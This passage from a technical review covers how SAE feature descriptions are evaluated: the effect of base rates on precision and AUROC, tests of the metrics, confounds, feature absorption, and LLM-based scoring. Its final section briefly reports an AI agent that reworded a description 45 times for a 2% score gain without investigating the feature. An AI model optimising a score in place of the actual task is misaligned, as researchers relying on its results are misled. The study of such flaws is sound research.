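Someone who saw only the balanced results might use this feature to monitor a model for medical advice, and four in five of its alarms would be false. AUROC does not reveal this problem either, since it is 0.89 in both columns. Accuracy, the share of all passages that the feature gets right, is misleading here because the feature scores 98.3% on the large set, while a feature that never fired would score 99.5%.

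The dependence is easy to write down. If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When the base rate is 0.5%, even a small false positive rate f produces more false positives than true positives. Precision and F1 therefore mean little without the test set's base rate. A reader who knows both f and the recall r can calculate the precision at whatever base rate they expect in practice.

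A balanced set can still be good enough for ranking methods. Wu and colleagues computed F1 on sets where half the passages contained the concept, then added 3,600 passages without it, lowering the base rate to about 1%. The order of the methods changed little, although two did substantially worse.

A low F1 also doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, which may be spread over several features. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), one SAE feature detected photographs of tench, a kind of fish, with an F1 of 0.446. Requiring five features to fire together raised this to 0.768. SAEs of that type did best with more than one feature for 13 of the 15 concepts tested. But when the comparison included a second type of SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features active at a time, a single feature from the second type scored best for 12 of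 the 15.

### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

Suppose another feature fires on 500 of the 100,000 passages, and all 500 give medical advice. Someone describes the feature as "advice about medicines", which fits only 250 of those passages and no others, so the description misses half of the passages the feature fires on. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.50, so F1 is 0.67. But AUROC is 0.999, because the feature fires on only 250 of the 99,750 passages that don't fit the description.

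AUROC falls much further when the description is too broad instead of too narrow. Suppose the description is "health", which is true of the 500 passages and of another 500 on which the feature doesn't fire. Precision is then 1 and recall is 0.50. The broad and narrow descriptions have the same F1 (0.67) and the same correlation (0.71), but AUROC is 0.75 for the broad one and almost 1 for the narrow one.

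Incomplete labels could produce the same numbers. If the right description is "advice about medicines" but the labeller overlooked half the passages that fit it, F1 will again be 0.67 and AUROC 0.999. No score can distinguish a narrow description from incomplete labels, but reading some of the 250 unlabelled passages would usually show which is the problem.

### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this kind of example into a test of 18 metrics. They first showed that 19 existing evaluation methods fit one framework, NeuronEval. Each method compares activations with concept labels for the same inputs. The methods differ in the metric, the source of the labels, the choice of inputs, and whether a label applies to a whole input or to a single token or pixel.

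The missing-labels test removes a random half of the correct labels for a neuron, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, as if the description were too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric's result on each test is the share of neurons for which its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a metric had to exceed 90% on both tests, for real neurons and for idealised ones that fire exactly when the concept is present. The real neurons came from eight settings, covering image models and two sizes of GPT-2.

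Oikarinen and colleagues want to know how well a description predicts the neuron, so they treat the neuron's firing as the truth and the label as the prediction. This reverses precision and recall from the definitions above. Their "recall" is the share of firings in which the concept is present, which is our precision, and their "precision" is our recall. Their appendix defines "inverse AUC" with the activations as predictions and the labels as truth, so it is the usual AUROC. Their "inverse AUPRC" is likewise the usual AUPRC.

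| Metric, as defined above | Name in the paper | Score fell when labels were missing | Score fell when labels were added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Recall | Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| F1 | F1-score | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| AUROC | Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | Fail |
| AUPRC | Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | Borderline |
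| AUPRC with firing as the truth | AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| Correlation | Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |

The percentages are for the real neurons. Cosine similarity is the correlation formula without subtracting the averages.

Adding labels can't lower precision, because no firing loses its label. Removing labels at random leaves recall about the same, because the feature still fires on about the same fraction of the remaining labeled examples. By chance, recall falls slightly for about half the neurons and rises slightly for the rest.

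AUROC fails because it barely responds to missing labels when a concept is rare. For an idealised neuron, removing half the labels lowers AUROC by 0.17 if the concept is present in half of inputs, by 0.026 if it is present in a tenth, and by only 0.0003 if it is present in a thousandth. F1 falls by a third in every case. The real neurons followed the same pattern. On a dataset of birds where each concept appears in at least 5% of images, AUROC fell for every neuron. In a model trained on ImageNet, where each class makes up 0.1% of the images, it fell for only 21% of neurons. SAE features often fire on an even smaller share of inputs.

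The cut-off of 0.001 is somewhat arbitrary. With a cut-off ten times lower, AUROC would have counted as falling for 78% of the neurons in the ImageNet model. AUROC therefore tends to fall, as it should, when a description is too narrow, but for a rare concept the drop is so small that errors in real labels could easily hide it. Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that no fixed cut-off solves this problem in principle, because the drop will be smaller than the cut-off if the concept is rare enough.

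Real descriptions may not be wrong at random. For example, someone who describes a dog neuron as "terriers" leaves out particular breeds. Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether this matters by replacing the random labels with real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a database that organises nouns by meaning. On the missing-labels test, AUROC fell for 54% of neurons with real subclasses and 52% with random ones, while F1 fell for 92% and 97% respectively. The random labels therefore seem to be a fair model of the real errors.

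The usual AUPRC is borderline because it failed in one case, an idealised neuron whose concept is present in half the inputs. Doubling the labels then marks nearly every input as having the concept, so precision is close to 1 at any threshold. This failure hardly matters for SAE features, which are much rarer.

### What judging top examples measures

Many studies evaluate a feature's description by showing people the inputs that activate the feature most and asking whether each one fits the description. The share that fits measures precision at a very high activation threshold, but not recall.

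Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires on pets. Given pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. All three are animals, so the description "animal" has a precision of 1, the same as "pet", but its recall is only 0.5 because the neuron fires on three of the six animals. The description "dog" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.67. Only "pet" scores 1 on both, so only it has an IoU of 1. They think this partly explains the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

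Measuring recall for a rare concept takes much more labelling than measuring precision, which gives researchers a practical reason to stop at precision. In the medical advice example, the 98,000 passages on which the feature doesn't fire include 100 that give medical advice. A person who reads 1,000 of the 98,000 at random will find one such passage on average. About 36% of the time they will find none and conclude that recall is perfect, when it is 0.80. If they find two, they will estimate recall at 0.67.

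Oikarinen and colleagues suggest sampling strongly activating inputs more heavily and correcting for this in the calculation. Without the correction, the result moves closer to precision, which is why correlation fails the extra-labels test when half the sample consists of top examples. Another option is to measure precision by having people judge the feature's firings, and recall by running the feature on texts that a language model writes about the concept. Huang and colleagues combined two sources in this way. This makes sense because recall doesn't depend on the base rate, but the generated texts must resemble those in which the concept normally occurs.

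### Neurons whose function is known

Oikarinen and colleagues call their tests necessary but not sufficient, so a metric that passes may still be poor. They therefore also tried the metrics on neurons whose function is known, mostly in the last layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored every neuron against every candidate description and checked whether correct pairs scored higher than incorrect ones. They summarised how well each metric did this with a separate AUPRC, on which a perfect metric would score 1 and random guessing about 0.

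Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87 and AUPRC with firing as the truth at 0.84. F1 and IoU both scored 0.81. In the usual terms, recall scored 0.80, AUROC 0.76, the usual AUPRC 0.69 and precision 0.67. This order roughly matches the earlier tests, although recall failed one of them and still scored almost as high as F1.

The average score for precision combines two very different results. With the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes as candidates, precision separated correct from incorrect descriptions almost perfectly, scoring 0.999. When the researchers added 400 broader classes, with a neuron for each, the score for precision dropped to 0.08, while F1 fell only to 0.88. The images that activate a neuron for a narrow class also belong to the broader class, so the broad description gets as high a precision as the correct one.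 An evaluation that relies on top examples can therefore look very reliable if it doesn't include descriptions that are too general.

Correlation and cosine similarity probably did better than F1 because they use the full range of activations. F1 needs a threshold, which discards that information, and a single cut-off is unlikely to suit every neuron. But cosine similarity has a serious flaw in that it is sensitive to constant shifts in activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one model, the cosine similarity score dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while all the other metrics stayed the same. The shift is trivial because the next layer could cancel it by adjusting a constant. Cosine similarity had passed both earlier tests, so passing them isn't enough to show that a metric is reliable.

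The case for correlation is good but not conclusive. Last-layer neurons learn to match class labels, and Oikarinen and colleagues caution that hidden neurons may behave differently. A few very strong activations can also dominate a correlation, which is a problem if the feature's weaker activations have another meaning. Reporting precision and recall alongside correlation is safer because they show whether a description is too broad or too narrow.

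### When AUROC is still useful

Oikarinen and colleagues' tests keep the feature fixed and change the labels. Researchers often want to do the reverse and compare several detectors on the same labels. The base rate is then the same for every detector, so AUROC's insensitivity to it does no harm. AUROC also doesn't require choosing a threshold for each detector, which matters when their activations are on different scales.

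Wu and colleagues used AUROC in this way on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from existing descriptions of SAE features. The features with those descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.695, which the researchers attributed partly to the descriptions being poor. When they instead used labelled training examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the average on separate test passages rose to 0.917, so for many concepts the SAE had a much better detector than the feature with that description. A direction computed from the difference between the average activity with and without the concept scored 0.942. Counting words scored 0.914, which suggests that many of the concepts could be detected from vocabulary alone.

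*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used the same benchmark to test a new method that uses regions of the model's activity as detectors. At one layer, the method scored 0.937, against 0.911 for the best-matching SAE features. This is a fair comparison of how well the two methods rank passages, because the passages and labels were fixed, but the scores don't measure how many false alarms either method would raise in ordinary text.

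McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity alone is a bad reason to prefer AUPRC to AUROC, although many researchers would recommend AUPRC for rare concepts. They define a mistake as two neighbouring examples ranked in the wrong order, and prove that correcting any one mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more if the mistake is nearer the top of the ranking.

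The five passages from earlier show how AUROC and AUPRC differ. Their activations were 9, 7, 4, 2 and 0, with the concept present at 7 and 2, so two passages without the concept rank above passages with it. Swapping the top two passages raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.67 and AUPRC from 0.50 to 0.75. Swapping the third and fourth instead also raises AUROC to 0.67, but raises AUPRC only to 0.58.

Whether AUROC or AUPRC is better depends on what the detector is for. If a reviewer will read only the few passages with the highest activations, mistakes near the top matter most and AUPRC is the better guide. When nobody has decided how to use the detector, McDermott and colleagues favour AUROC because they see no reason to weight some mistakes more than others. They also warn that AUPRC can favour improvements in groups where the concept is common. For example, a detector of medical advice could gain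 more AUPRC by improving on health forums than on news articles, where such advice is rare.

The two often rank detectors in the same order anyway. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that they can disagree about two detectors only if the detectors' curves cross. The paper adds that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise for small samples, especially when few examples are positive.

AUROC is also useful when the labels are incomplete. Some studies use a language model or image generator to produce examples of the concept and treat everything in an ordinary dataset as lacking it. Some of the examples in that dataset do contain the concept, and the feature may correctly fire on them. F1 would count each of these firings as an error, whereas AUROC hardly changes if they are few. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore consider AUROC suitable for such data, provided that it isn't the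 only evidence, because the same insensitivity prevents it from detecting a description that is too narrow.

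## Testing features against confounds and missed cases

A high AUROC or F1 shows that a feature separates two sets of texts. If the sets differ in anything besides the concept, the feature may be responding to that other difference, called a confound.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that a single SAE feature distinguished human texts from ChatGPT texts in one dataset with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation, but the score alone could have led someone to label it "AI-written text". The researchers used only the activation on each text's last token, and in this dataset the AI texts more often end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. In another dataset, a feature that fires on strings of numbers picked out headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUROC of 0.78.

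Adding more test texts from the same source would not reveal the confound. Suppose 80% of the AI texts and 20% of the human texts end with a full stop. A feature that only detects final full stops will have an AUROC of (0.80 + 1 − 0.20)/2, or 0.80, however many texts the researcher adds. On a test set where equal shares of the AI and human texts end with a full stop, the same feature will score 0.5.

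A feature's apparent errors are sometimes errors in the labels. In the same study, one feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset labels as grammatical. The researchers had three language models vote on whether 1,000 of the sentences were grammatical, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On sentences with disputed labels, the feature matched the vote more often than a classifier trained on the original labels did.

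### Features that seem to detect reasoning

Confounds are especially hard to avoid with a behaviour like reasoning, because written reasoning has its own stock phrases, such as "wait" and "let's break this down". Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing activations on texts with and without step-by-step reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features found this way track the reasoning or only the phrases.

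They sampled 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary texts, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. The reasoning texts came from one of two collections, either solutions to hard mathematics problems or answers to questions on many subjects. The researchers ranked the features by Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread:

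d = (average on reasoning texts − average on ordinary texts) / pooled standard deviation

The researchers took the top 100 features as candidates. As a check, they repeated the selection in one setting, ranking features by AUROC, and reached the same conclusions. The features they chose this way had an average AUROC of only 0.667, which means many were weak detectors of reasoning texts.

The two collections also produced largely different candidates. In the two Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for one collection were in the top 100 for the other. Features that track reasoning in general should have ranked highly for both.

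The main experiment tested whether a few words were enough to activate the candidates. For each candidate, the researchers found the tokens on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning texts and inserted some of them into ordinary texts. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering them through the text, and kept the one with the largest effect. They used Cohen's d to compare 500 texts with insertions to 500 without.

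The study covered 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, collection and ranking method. In the 14 main ones, insertion alone raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates by a measurable amount. In the other eight, the range was 43% to 96%. These totals include small effects, which the combined results for the main configurations show separately:

| Effect of inserting tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
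|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

If activations are normally distributed, a text with insertions has a higher activation than one without them only 56% of the time when d is 0.2, and 71% of the time when d is 0.8. A few inserted words do have a substantial effect on more than half of the candidates, but given these figures, it would be misleading to say that they fully activate up to 90%.

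Token insertion changes the text, not the feature, so it tests what causes the feature to fire but not how the firing affects the model's output. A positive result is also weaker evidence against an interpretation than it may seem, because almost any feature should activate more when the tokens it responds to most strongly are inserted. A real "medical advice" feature would probably respond to "take two tablets daily" in the middle of a football report. The experiments covered only candidate reasoning features, so they don't show how often a feature with an undisputed meaning would fail the same test.

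Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour stock phrases. They model the activity on a reasoning text as a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus variation spread evenly over many directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. With a penalty on total activation, the best solution in their model shrinks the value along every direction by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller to zero. Suppose the cue has strength 1, the variation has total strength 1 spread over 100 directions, and the fixed amount is 0.1. The cue keeps a strength of 0.9. The variation has a typical size of only 0.1 in each direction, so it keeps only about 15% of its energy (the sum of its squares). Over 400 directions, it keeps only about 1%. The argument depends on this even spread. If reasoning also had a few strong directions of its own, an SAE could keep those.

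### Counterexamples from a language model

About a quarter of the candidate features barely responded to inserted tokens. The researchers took up to 20 of these from each configuration and used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to guess what each feature detects and then look for counterexamples. Gemini wrote texts that contained no reasoning but might still activate the feature. It also paraphrased the reasoning texts that activated the feature most, in ways meant to keep their meaning without activating the feature.

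A text without reasoning counted as a success if it raised the activation above half of the feature's maximum on reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds, and Gemini then gave a verdict from all the evidence.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on a passage that planned an explanation of image captioning, but not on a paraphrase of that passage. It also fired on a text telling tourists that to reach a temple they must first cross a jungle and then a river. Gemini's explanation, based on these results, was that the feature detects a sentence pattern in which a purpose comes first and words like "first", "then" and "must" follow.

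None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations qualified as a reasoning feature. The same was true of 126 further tests in the other configurations.

To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a feature had to fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, not fire on phrases that merely accompany reasoning, and keep firing when a paraphrase preserved the logic. Few features of any kind would meet this standard, because Gemini searched for counterexamples without measuring how common they are in ordinary text. It wrote five texts of each kind per round, so it had up to 50 attempts at each. Even if each attempt had a 10% chance of success, Gemini would find at least three successes of each kind for about 79% of features.

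In practice, the features failed much more easily than that. The paper reports search lengths for 153 features, and three quarters of those searches ended within two rounds. By then Gemini had made at most ten attempts of each kind, so at least three in ten must have succeeded.

The paraphrases are more open to doubt. The original captioning plan was in the first person ("I needed to describe"), while the paraphrase was an impersonal account of where such an explanation starts. A reader could reasonably think that the paraphrase describes reasoning but contains none, in which case the feature should not have fired. The result depends on whether Gemini preserved the reasoning as well as the topic.

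Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by differences in activation. Reasoning could still be spread over many features, or one feature could respond both to a phrase and to some aspect of the reasoning. The researchers also amplified three candidate features in one model. Accuracy on two sets of hard questions stayed the same or fell, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%, but they do not consider such results reliable evidence of whether a feature represents reasoning.

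### Random and hard negatives

The text about the temple is a hard negative, a text that lacks the concept but resembles texts that have it. Researchers usually draw negatives at random, which makes the test easy because most random texts are unrelated to the concept. For a "medical advice" feature, good hard negatives would be a pharmacology textbook, which uses medical vocabulary but gives no advice, and a plumber's instructions, which give advice about plumbing.

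Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much the choice of negatives matters. They mainly studied massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of a model's activity. These values can make one direction account for up to 99.9% of the activity's variance. SAEs trained from different random initializations tend to reconstruct this direction from different features. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that seemed most important in one SAE had no match in another.

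They had one language model describe features and another take a test similar to Paulo and colleagues' detection test. They scored it with AUROC, which here measures how well the description predicts firing, rather than how well the feature's activations detect a concept. The harder negatives were excerpts on which the feature did not fire but a feature with a similar decoder direction did. The table gives the average scores for 100 randomly chosen features in each model's standard SAE.

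| Model | AUROC with random negatives | AUROC with harder negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

Harder negatives lowered the score for every model by 0.08 to 0.16. With random negatives, the descriptions for Gemma-2-9B looked clearly better than those for GPT-2, but with harder negatives the two were level. The same happened when the two language models swapped roles. Many descriptions apparently identify a feature's general subject but not what distinguishes it from similar features.

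Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, also found it difficult to distinguish thematically similar features in Llama 3.1 8B. The example in their title shows that hard negatives need to cover similar spelling as well as similar meaning. A researcher who chose them only by theme would test a coffee feature on "tea" but miss "coffin".

A low score on harder negatives can result from a gap in the feature rather than a description that is too broad. Suppose the description is "words beginning with S", and one of the negatives is "short", on which a similar feature fires instead. The description is true of "short", so the model that uses it will wrongly predict that the feature fires.

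### Generating texts that should activate a feature

Tian and colleagues found such gaps by having a language model imitate a feature's examples. The test doesn't need a description of the feature, so a bad description can't be mistaken for a bad feature. For each feature, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples, ten with the highest activations and five sampled with a preference for stronger ones, and had it write ten new texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding a description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, probably because many descriptions were too general.

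Chance explains few of the low scores, even though each feature was tested on only ten texts. A feature that truly fires on 90% of similar texts would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 0.16% of the time, which would account for only about two of the 82 apparently interpretable features with such scores. The language model also did not inflate the scores by copying long passages. A new text shared a run of five or more tokens with a real example 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for two real examples.

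Interpretability scores correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24). Sensitivity was also lower in SAEs with more features. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The researchers found the same trend in seven types of SAE, including one designed to avoid the problems that come with size. They excluded rare features and those that needed long passages, which made up 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

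Sensitivity resembles recall, but it covers only texts like the examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences, because the feature does not fire on the French phrase at all. A language model given only English examples will probably write more English, so this feature could have perfect sensitivity and still miss every French use of the phrase. Someone has to decide that the concept includes the French phrase to find that gap.

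### When a specific feature replaces a general one

Many missed cases result from how SAEs learn. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes feature absorption, in which a general feature does not fire on certain inputs because a more specific feature fires in its place.

Suppose the model's activity on any word beginning with S includes one unit along a "starts with S" direction. On "short", it also includes one unit along a perpendicular direction that represents that word. An SAE could reconstruct this activity exactly with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It could also do so with a single "short" feature whose decoder direction is halfway between those two directions, which needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41.

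Training favours the single feature because it keeps the total activation smaller. After training, the general feature still fires on "sun" and "seven" but not on "short".

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. They then changed the data so that a feature present 5% of the time occurred only together with one present 25% of the time. The SAE's version of the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of its cases, for a recall of 0.80 with perfect precision.

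The Gemma 2 2B feature that misses "short" still had an F1 of 0.81 for words beginning with S. To find where the missing information was, the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and zeroed SAE features one at a time. Removing the "short" feature weakened the model's preference for S far more than removing any other. Once they subtracted the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. So the model had represented the first letter, but the SAE had assigned it to the "short" feature.

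The researchers had found the "starts with S" direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's whole activity. They used such probes to measure absorption across hundreds of SAEs. A word counts as absorbed if the probe correctly identifies its first letter, none of the SAE's main features for that letter fires, and removing one other feature has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. That other feature's direction must also partly match the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words whose first letter the probe identifies correctly.

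They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more in SAEs that were larger or had fewer active features per token. The true rates are probably higher, because the measure excludes words that several features absorb together and words on which the main feature fires only weakly. The measure also doesn't work in the last third of the model, where information about the first letter has already moved to other tokens.

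*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates absorption with a feature that fires on seven out of ten words for its letter while other features cover the remaining three, so recall is 70% and absorption is 30%. The two add up to 100% only because other features cover every missed word, which isn't always the case. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, the correlation between the overall rate of missed words and the absorption rate was only 0.15. Some SAEs had no feature for the letter at all, so absorption couldn't occur.

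The same paper argues that a specific feature's concept is not always a subset of a general feature's concept. One SAE's main feature for S had a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.76, and on some of the words it missed, a feature for "st" fired instead. But none of the absorbing features fired only where the main feature's concept applied, and each typically accounted for about 1% of the missed words. A researcher who tests a few likely exceptions, such as "short", will therefore find only a small part of what such a feature misses.

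### Concepts spread over several features

Sometimes an SAE has no general feature for a concept, only several specific ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. If each feature fires on a third of all punctuation marks and on nothing else, each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.33, an F1 of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.67. Anyone looking for a single punctuation feature would conclude that the SAE represents punctuation badly, although the three features together detect it perfectly.

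To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained probes on one SAE feature, then two, then three, and so on. If an extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. In one SAE, F1 for the letter L jumped with the second feature, because one feature fires on lowercase "l" and the other on uppercase "L". For N, a single feature did about as well as several. The researchers don't consider this kind of split a serious problem, because the parts are easy to find and describe. Absorption is harder to deal with, because the cases a feature misses look arbitrary.

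If splitting were the only reason single features miss cases, a probe combining enough features should match one trained on the model's whole activity. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising basketball players' names to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each dataset, the researchers chose the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a probe on them.

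Using more features improved the SAE probes, which used up to 128 in the main tests, but they beat the best ordinary method on only 2.2% of the datasets. When the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also offered no overall advantage when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. Even with many features, they therefore don't seem to recover all the information about these concepts in the model's activity.

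The choice of baseline had a large effect on this comparison. The probes above used only the last token. When the researchers instead took each SAE feature's maximum over all tokens, SAE probes won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets. But the ordinary probes still used only one token. When they could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

Combining features also doesn't protect against confounds, because the classifier will use anything that separates the training labels. An ordinary probe trained to recognise ChatGPT's writing responded to punctuation, as the single feature did. With SAE probes, it is at least possible to inspect the features being combined. The researchers had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then kept only the most relevant. On altered test data, this raised AUROC by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052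 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. These gains are small compared with the drop from 0.99 to 0.64 on French text, which came from the "living room" feature itself and not from irrelevant features in the probe.

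## Scoring written descriptions by how well they predict activations

F1 and AUROC compare a feature's activations with texts labeled for the concept, and nobody can label texts for a million descriptions. Researchers instead give each description to a language model, the scorer, which predicts when the feature fires. The closer the predictions are to the recorded activations, the higher the description's score. Like F1 and AUROC, these scores test only the input claim.

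### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, using GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 wrote each description from the five 64-token excerpts with the highest activations. In a separate step called simulation, GPT-4 was given only the description and some excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations across all tokens.

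Suppose a feature fires on words ending in "at", but its description is "pets". In "the cat lay on the mat", the real activations are 0, 8, 0, 0, 0 and 6. A scorer given this description might predict 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.76, which is high for a wrong description, so the test needs many more tokens. Halving every prediction would leave the score at 0.76, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

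OpenAI's researchers warned that a description with a high simulation score could do very badly on unusual texts. Simulation is also expensive, because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 3.1 70B. Simulating one token at a time would cost about $18,700. A faster version would cost about $3,600, but many commercial models don't support it. Of their two main alternatives, detection would cost about $590 and fuzzing about $680.

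In detection, the scorer gets the description and a passage, and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the description. The software marks the tokens where the feature fires, or other tokens if it doesn't fire in the passage. Researchers usually report AUROC or balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scorer's accuracy on firing passages and its accuracy on non-firing passages. Guessing gives 0.5 on both metrics.

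The two tests can disagree. For example, a feature might fire on "the" only in legal contracts, while its description mentions only the word "the". The description would do well on fuzzing, because the scorer can check whether the marks are on "the", but badly on detection, because nearly every English passage contains "the". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both. They also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

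### Choosing the test passages

Random passages are a poor test of a rare feature. According to Paulo and colleagues, an SAE feature fires on less than 0.01% of passages, so the chance that it fires on any of ten random passages is less than 0.1%. Researchers have usually dealt with this by taking half the test passages from those with the highest activations and half at random. This makes scores from small samples more stable, but also raises them.

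Strong firings are easier to predict than weak ones, especially from a description written using strong firings. Suppose a scorer recognises 95% of the passages in the strongest tenth of a feature's firings and 60% of those in the weaker firings, and correctly rejects 95% of passages on which the feature doesn't fire. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95 if all the test firings come from the strongest tenth, but only 0.79 if they are sampled evenly from the whole range.

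As with labelled texts, testing on equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages hides false alarms. If the feature fires on one passage in 10,000, a scorer with a balanced accuracy above 0.9 can still be wrong about nearly every passage where it predicts the feature will fire.

In simulation, mixing top excerpts with random ones also gives credit for telling the two groups apart, even to a scorer that can't say which tokens matter. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, separates this credit from the rest:

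r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r is the simulation score, r_w is the within-excerpt correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the averages. The ratio η² is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. If a scorer predicts the same value for every token in an excerpt, η̂ is 1, the first term is zero and the score is at most η.

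For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's token-by-token predictions scored an average of 0.160. Predicting 1 for the first five excerpts in the released file and 0 for the others scored 0.227, because OpenAI had listed the top excerpts first. GPT-4 never saw that order, and a description that correctly names the subject of the top excerpts deserves some credit. But the overall score doesn't show whether the description also picks out the right tokens, so Chen recommends reporting the within-excerpt part as well.

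### When careful descriptions score worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne, of the SPAR research programme, found that descriptions written to be more accurate can get lower scores. They first examined descriptions that Delphi, the software released by Paulo and colleagues, had written for 50 features in a Gemma 2 2B SAE. They judged 19 to be failures. Seven didn't match the range of the feature's firings, seven described the inputs of features that are easier to understand from their outputs, two were factually wrong and three were hard to read.

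Interpretability researchers then wrote their own descriptions, using test prompts and steering as well as the usual examples. On 27 features, their descriptions averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's. One of Delphi's descriptions was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5%. The human description of the same feature also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the features' weaker firings are too varied to describe briefly, so a careful description needs qualifications that the scorer can't easily apply. They consider this weak evidence that the SAE's features are the limiting factor. The human descriptions may also have been less accurate than their writers believed, and a stronger scorer than Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, might have made better use of them.

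Selecting descriptions by score favours those that suit the scorer. A simple script tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one. It beat both Delphi and an AI agent that could run experiments on the features. The agent once made 45 attempts at rewording a description for a 2% gain, without investigating the feature any further.

### Shortcuts in the test items

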